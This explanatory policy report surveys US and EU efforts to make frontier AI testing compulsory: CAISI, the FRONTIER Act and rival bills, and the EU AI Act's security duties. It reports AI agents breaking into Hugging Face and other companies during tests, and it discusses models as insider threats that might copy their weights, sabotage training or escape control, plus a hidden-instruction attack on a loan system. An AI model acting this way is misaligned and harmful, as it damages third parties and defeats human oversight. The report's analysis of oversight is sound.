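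There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which makes the scores less trustworthy. But the government could publish its definitions, its deadlines and a way to appeal without revealing any questions. An official quoted by The Next Web did not claim that the whole framework was classified, and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, so the secrecy seems to be at least partly a choice.

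CAISI's results have also become harder to get. In June, the administration told the centre to stop publishing its findings, according to reports cited by Budd (2026). Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it publish again where possible, arguing that open results help researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. The centre's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, but in November the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing research.

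A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases. Supporters might reply that companies want to stay on good terms with the government, as a source told Axios, and that since June they have known officials have other ways to pressure them. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it also means the consequences of refusing depend on what officials decide at the time.

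The government also has few people to do the testing. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, and says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. CAISI has lost two directors in 2026, one after four days and the other after about three months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick about these departures. NIST's head now runs CAISI as acting director. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention.

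According to Transformer, the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately. It has respected technical staff, and the NSA can add expertise in hacking. A House bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, which would pay for more tests. Developers could still ignore the results, and some members of Congress have proposed making testing compulsory.

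## US bills that would make testing compulsory

The bills in Congress that would make testing compulsory differ mainly over who would do the testing and who could stop a release. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

### The break-in that sponsors cite

Sponsors often point to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacking agent ran on two models, one of them an internal prototype, and entered several outside systems, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July and said it had intentionally left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test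 environment connected to the internet.

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presents the bill as a response to the incident. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

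The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed testing bill, was influenced less by the incident. Its sponsors had published a forerunner on 4 June, and the bill's text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's admission. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still trying in August to add language on containing AI systems.

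The break-in also does not fit well as an argument for testing before release. It happened while OpenAI was running a test, so a requirement to submit models shortly before release might have come too late. Rules on how companies use and test models internally are more relevant, but only some of the proposals include them.

### Government testers

Suppose a large developer tests a model before release, and the model breaks into copies of several banks' networks and reaches the payment systems without human help. The company still wants to release it, with filters that refuse hacking requests. The proposals differ on who would be told the result and who could stop the release.

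The American AI Security Act, proposed by Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the models could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the company could generally deploy the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations.

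In the bank case, the NSA would learn of the problem from the company's test results or its own review. It might recommend that only vetted security firms get the model at first. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. That rule protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means a dangerous model could be released because the agency was too overworked to decide in time.

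In the June *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Gottheimer (2026) argued that Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model showed responsible companies cooperating with the government, but that nobody should count on every company doing so. He also said private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, would have a new AI Safety Board test models instead of the NSA. Their bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The board would get 45 days' access to a model, two weeks more than the NSA's basic period.

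Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to run the tests. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have 90 days from enactment to start standardised tests, some of them classified. The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including threats to critical infrastructure, so the bank result would probably count.

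### Licensed assessors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the examining to private organisations that the government would license. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill. Its text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds duties as developers grow:

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report on each new model by the time it is released, and reports critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
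- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. It reports at least every six months, and its work covers the company's internal use of models.

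The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license the assessors.

In the bank case, what happens next depends largely on who ran the test. A licensed assessor who finds the problem and decides that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The assessor would have to estimate how much a real attack on banks might cost, and decide whether a risk from an unreleased model is imminent.

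If the assessor thinks the risk is real but not imminent, and this finding overturns an earlier favourable report, the assessor has seven days to report it to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.

If the company's own staff find the problem, no such deadline applies. The bill defines a critical safety incident as tampering with or theft of model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk. A worrying test result doesn't meet that definition, but the company would have to include it in the public report at release, possibly with redactions, and perhaps in a quarterly summary of risks from internal use. The assessor may request any relevant record, but only if they know what to request.

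A model might still be acceptable after a serious finding, because the bill treats safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A model that can break into banks can also help banks find their weak points, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

The Secretary of Commerce could stop the release with a provisional order, effective as soon as the company receives it. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too close. The order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

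A company can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request. The company can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one follows, unless it claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the sudden restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June, though an official might still use another law by giving a different reason.

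### A judge, a duty of care or a lost contract

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Its thresholds are similar, at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. To halt the model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it.

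Under Anthropic's draft, the department in the bank case would learn the result about as quickly as under the FRONTIER Act, but the model could go on sale while the judge considered the request. Banks may therefore be exposed while the government tries to prove its case, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a company may lose weeks of sales over a danger that turns out to be minor.

Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of certain models, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz said the talks dealt with biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill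 covered only those threats, it might not apply to the bank case.

In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that large AI developers pass a review before they could win federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. CAISI would lead the work on the mandatory requirements. They would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The group also asked Congress for a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. A developer that failed the review would lose government business but could still sell the model to everyone else, so the penalty would do little to a company with few federal customers.

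| Proposal | Who learns of the bank result | How fast | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | During a review of 30 to 60 days | The NSA, unless it misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, from a licensed assessor | 72 hours if the risk is imminent | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, from a registered evaluator | 72 hours after the assessment, if the risk is imminent | A federal judge, at the department's request |
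| Senate talks | Negotiators disagreed over who would run tests | No deadline reported | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| Contracts plan | CAISI | During a review before release | Nobody, but the company loses access to federal contracts |

### Who sets the standard

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked for compulsory independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

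Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each company would choose the risk thresholds in its own framework. A yearly audit would check whether the company follows its framework, so a company with an undemanding one could pass easily. Licensed assessors would judge whether the framework is adequate, but they would propose their own tests and benchmarks when applying for a licence. The standard in the bank case would therefore depend on the company, the assessor and an official, whose view would matter most when approving the assessor's methods.

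The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds that determine which companies and models the law covers, but could not lower them. If developers found ways to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the rules to those models.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's post, yet the office would have to write three sets of regulations within 180 days. The bill provides fees to cover registering developers but no other money for the office. The June draft, by contrast, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

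A very large developer would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for new clients. If writing the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the requirement might not apply until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Who pays the evaluator

Developers would hire the evaluators under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act sets the same condition for the yearly audit and bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed assessors to the Under Secretary.

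A fixed fee removes the most obvious pressure on evaluators to be lenient, but those that want their contracts renewed still have a reason to go easy on the company. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by taking away an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the company failed to act. But the bill also protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone hurt by an attack that an assessor should have foreseen could sue only for wilful misconduct, and only over death or serious physical injury. Banks that lost money in the attack could not recover it from the assessor.

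This protection may be needed for anyone to take the job, since few small organisations could survive a billion-dollar claim. But it leaves the licence as the main check on careless work. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent of the industry.

Some evaluators also want compulsory audits. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Organisations like hers might gain work from such a law, but her point is still fair. According to press reports cited by Lau and colleagues, the White House has considered another arrangement, an industry-backed regulator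 modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

### Whether state laws survive

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires companies with highly capable models to publish security policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published shortly before the bill became law. Illinois went further with S.B. 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models.

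The laws rely on different kinds of checking. Anyone can see whether a company has published a policy, but checking whether the company follows it requires access to its records and staff. The Illinois audits could therefore catch failures that a publication rule would miss. Neither kind of check shows whether the policy would have kept the model out of the banks.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The clause itself bars "new substantive obligations", so a court might have to decide whether that covers laws already in force.

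The federal bill would match or exceed the state rules it replaced on two points. It would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and to undergo yearly audits. The June draft's duties on frameworks also closely followed the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States would mostly lose the power to add stricter rules later. In return, their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million a day.

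Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued for a single federal rule, warning that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make America fall behind China. The coalition wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that in June the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft of that act within hours. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, while the FRONTIER Act sets no end date.

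### Opponents and the companies that the bills would regulate

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues against compulsory review in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). Its main target is the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which it says would let the Energy Department nationalise a technology if the department thought disaster likely enough. It argues that fewer people will want to advance the technology if the government can take over any company whose product is too good. Biometric Update describes the programme more mildly, as a way to give the government options for managing new risks. Reason's objection has less force against a 30-day review or a temporary suspension, though a month's delay could still be expensive in a market where rivals release new models often.

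President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as a "hoax" in September and suggested that strict regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress shouldn't rush. Technology groups argue that the cost of differing state rules is too great a burden, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

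Some campaigners object that testing doesn't go far enough. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws.

In September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that development should slow down. However, AP reports that it remains unclear how much oversight the companies would accept, and the September accord with Trump committed them only to voluntary measures.

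Anthropic has been the most specific about how federal and state rules should fit together. It supported SB 53 in 2025, though it said it preferred federal rules, and in June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its October draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which is consistent with its earlier positions only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The June restrictions also give Anthropic a direct interest in the draft's requirement for a judge. Under the draft, the government would probably have had to persuade a court that the weakness in the company's safeguards threatened catastrophic harm.

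The high threshold could also make the law harder to enforce. Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no disclosed incident has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials would so far have only forecasts to rely on, and a company's lawyers could attack any forecast as speculation. In the bank case, a judge might refuse to stop the model if it had only broken into copies of bank networks.

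### Where the bills stand after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will expire, and sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler announced in September, has had little time to advance since they introduced it on 10 November. It is now with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the AI Safety Board bill stalled in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol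 Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill that month.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trahan has been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would meet one of the coalition's main demands. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

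The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Thune and Cruz will be in the minority from January, and Klobuchar, who insists that developers work with government experts to test their models, will be in a stronger position. Anthropic's proposal was still an early private draft in November. The administration has not adopted the plan to tie contracts to a review.

Trump can still veto any bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans have sponsored testing bills, but AP found no consensus in Congress on the core ideas for a law, or on whether it should override state laws.

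## Security duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a binding law of the kind that sponsors in Congress want. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires security for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan (Article 15), and for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55). The European Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models since 2 August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems won't start until December 2027, partly because the technical standards for meeting them are late.

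Both articles apply to anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up copy of the amended Act).

### Article 15 and high-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes in the Act's Annex III or is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, under Annex I. A bank's customer-service chatbot is in neither group, so the bank mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. An AI system that the bank used to judge whether a person is creditworthy would be high-risk.

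The official text of *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an instruction that a loan applicant hid in a payslip would be an input designed to make the model err.

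The article is much less clear about how much protection is enough. Security measures have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and measures against AI-specific attacks are required only "where appropriate". The bank might filter out hidden text, or let the system recommend loans and leave approval to staff, but the article does not specify whether either measure would be enough. Finck (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Tübingen, finds shortcomings in the security provisions of both Article 15 and Article 55, and examines how hard they may be to apply given recent machine-learning research.

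Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance, because only biometric systems on that list may need an outside assessor. National authorities can inspect a system once it is in use. A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two.

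### Standards, the delay and the Cyber Resilience Act

Companies can get a more definite answer from a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

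A standard could turn "resilient" into a requirement to try a fixed set of hidden-instruction attacks on the loan system, record how many succeed and repeat the test after every major update. An inspector could check each step. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, already lists yes-or-no questions for the article, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A "yes" establishes that the reports exist, but the system may have done badly in the tests, so a useful standard would also need to specify acceptable results.

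The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, citing the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. ETSI's EN 304 223, which began as a UK code, is available but doesn't carry the presumption of conformity with the Act.

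For some manufacturers, the lack of standards could mean paying for an outside assessment. EU product laws sometimes let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer with high-risk AI in such a product can still do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitutes set by the Commission, that cover all the high-risk requirements.

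The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law that sets security requirements for software and other products with digital elements, offers another way to meet the security part of Article 15. Under a provision added in July, a high-risk system that falls under both laws counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection Article 15 requires, so a manufacturer can't ignore data poisoning. The accuracy and robustness requirements still apply. The provision doesn't help a bank that builds a loan system only for its own use, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies put on the market. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk rules.

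| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for systems with an Annex III purpose, such as credit scoring |
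| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay will leave some systems outside the rules for longer than the table suggests. If a vendor first sells a loan-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling that system to private banks without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. That gives vendors a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would improve security.

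### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the US FRONTIER Act, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered only in Europe. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may amend the threshold as technology changes, whereas the US bill would let officials only raise its threshold.

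Providers of these models have four duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the wording of the article, which requires them to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track and report serious incidents without undue delay;
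- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duty to test covers attacks carried out with AI, since a provider has to find out whether its model could help hackers. The cybersecurity duty mainly covers attacks on the model, including theft. A bank whose chatbot runs on such a model benefits indirectly from both, but neither duty requires anyone to test the bank's own chatbot.

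The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for model providers as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million. The Commission can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, for a misleading answer to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. Small companies that provide models don't get the lower ceiling that small providers of high-risk systems do. A model provider with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, compared with €600,000 for a provider of a loan-scoring system with the same turnover.

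### What signatories of the Code must protect

Article 55's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity is as vague as anything in Article 15, and no harmonised standard for it exists yet. In the absence of a standard, model providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

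In the sixth commitment of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. They must do so throughout a model's life, until they securely delete or publish its weights. An appendix lists measures such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting stored copies, controlling physical access to servers and screening staff. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

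Each signatory also has to define a "security goal" naming the attackers it is preparing for, which must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The chapter also treats models themselves as possible insider threats that might copy their own weights to another machine or sabotage training. This was unusual for a security code in 2025. It looks more sensible since the break-in at Hugging Face, although nobody has reported that OpenAI's models tried to copy their own weights.

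Before settling on this wording, the drafters used RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights, which defines each level by the attack a developer should probably be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers | Rough effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
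| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum for signatories. The non-profit evaluator METR used the same minimum in a sample safety framework that seems to follow this draft. The final commitment describes roughly the same attackers as SL3 but doesn't set a numbered level. METR (2025) then updated its sample to match.

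This change lets companies choose their own goal and phase in protections as models become more capable, but the Commission can no longer easily compare companies. If one developer promises to stop "sophisticated criminal groups" and another "determined non-state attackers", an official has to read both sets of measures to find out whether either is better protected. A fixed SL3 goal would also have had a weakness, because SL3 does not cover attacks by the states that probably have the most to gain from stealing a frontier model.

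The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. As open-weight models improve, the commitment will stop applying to more closed models unless their developers improve them too.

### Who may test, and who may stop a release

Article 55 doesn't specify who should do the adversarial testing. Recital 114, an explanatory passage of the Act, allows either internal testers or independent outside ones. The Code calls for both qualified independent evaluators and the developer's own staff. A developer doesn't need the independent evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

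Signatories could use the second exception widely if few evaluators qualify. To qualify under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security. The European Commission invited specialists to a workshop on detailed requirements, with places for members of the AI Office's existing Network of Evaluators. Signatories also promise that, after a model's release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access and will not retaliate legally against those who follow the rules.

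The Code also calls for testing of the company's own security, including simulated break-ins and rewards for outsiders who report flaws in its public-facing systems. Tests of a model's hacking ability don't show whether the company's servers are well protected.

In the case from the US bills, a developer finds before release that its model can break into copies of several banks' networks. A signatory in that position would compare the result with the risk levels in its own framework. If it judged the risk acceptable after adding safeguards, it could release the model without anyone's permission. It would explain the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, by the day of release or in some cases up to 15 working days later.

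The AI Office could then ask questions, evaluate the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it, though the company could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

After learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, a signatory has five days to send the AI Office an initial report, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would set a single deadline of 72 hours.

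### How the Code came about

According to HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and rights holders. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four working groups, three of which dealt only with models that pose systemic risk. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

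All participants could comment, answer surveys and attend working-group meetings, but model providers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The workshops made practical sense because the providers knew what their systems could do and would have to decide whether to sign the Code. They also gave the companies subject to the Code another chance to influence it.

HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, says the final text includes many of its recommendations, among them red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure procedures and bug bounties. The company sells such services, so it benefits when developers adopt these practices, but security specialists without that interest also recommend them.

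Civil society groups succeeded in keeping external evaluation in the Code, though with exceptions, but they had less success with the list of risks. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for other risks, but these threats are not on the fixed list. Campaigners therefore have a weaker claim under the Code when they raise discrimination than when they raise hacking.

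According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

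Refusing to sign the Code of Practice doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. Meta must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it has a published framework it can cite. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's commitments with the practices of eight developers and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

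Signing a code of practice also has limited legal value. According to the European Union's July amendments, codes don't give companies a presumption of conformity. Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, and the Commission considers their commitments when it sets a fine, but it can still fine a signatory that neglects the security of its servers.

### The AI Office's first four months

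The AI Office shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model. The Office alone supervises providers of general-purpose models. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos.

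The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that, by the time enforcement began, the office also had help from a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and from a panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting.

It also opened three channels for reporting suspected breaches. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that members of the public can complain about AI systems the office supervises, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set the duties of model providers. Insiders can report those breaches anonymously. Companies that build systems on someone else's model can also report them, but not anonymously by default. The vendor of the bank's chatbot could therefore report a model developer it suspected of poor security, but a customer whose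 account details leaked could not use that channel.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

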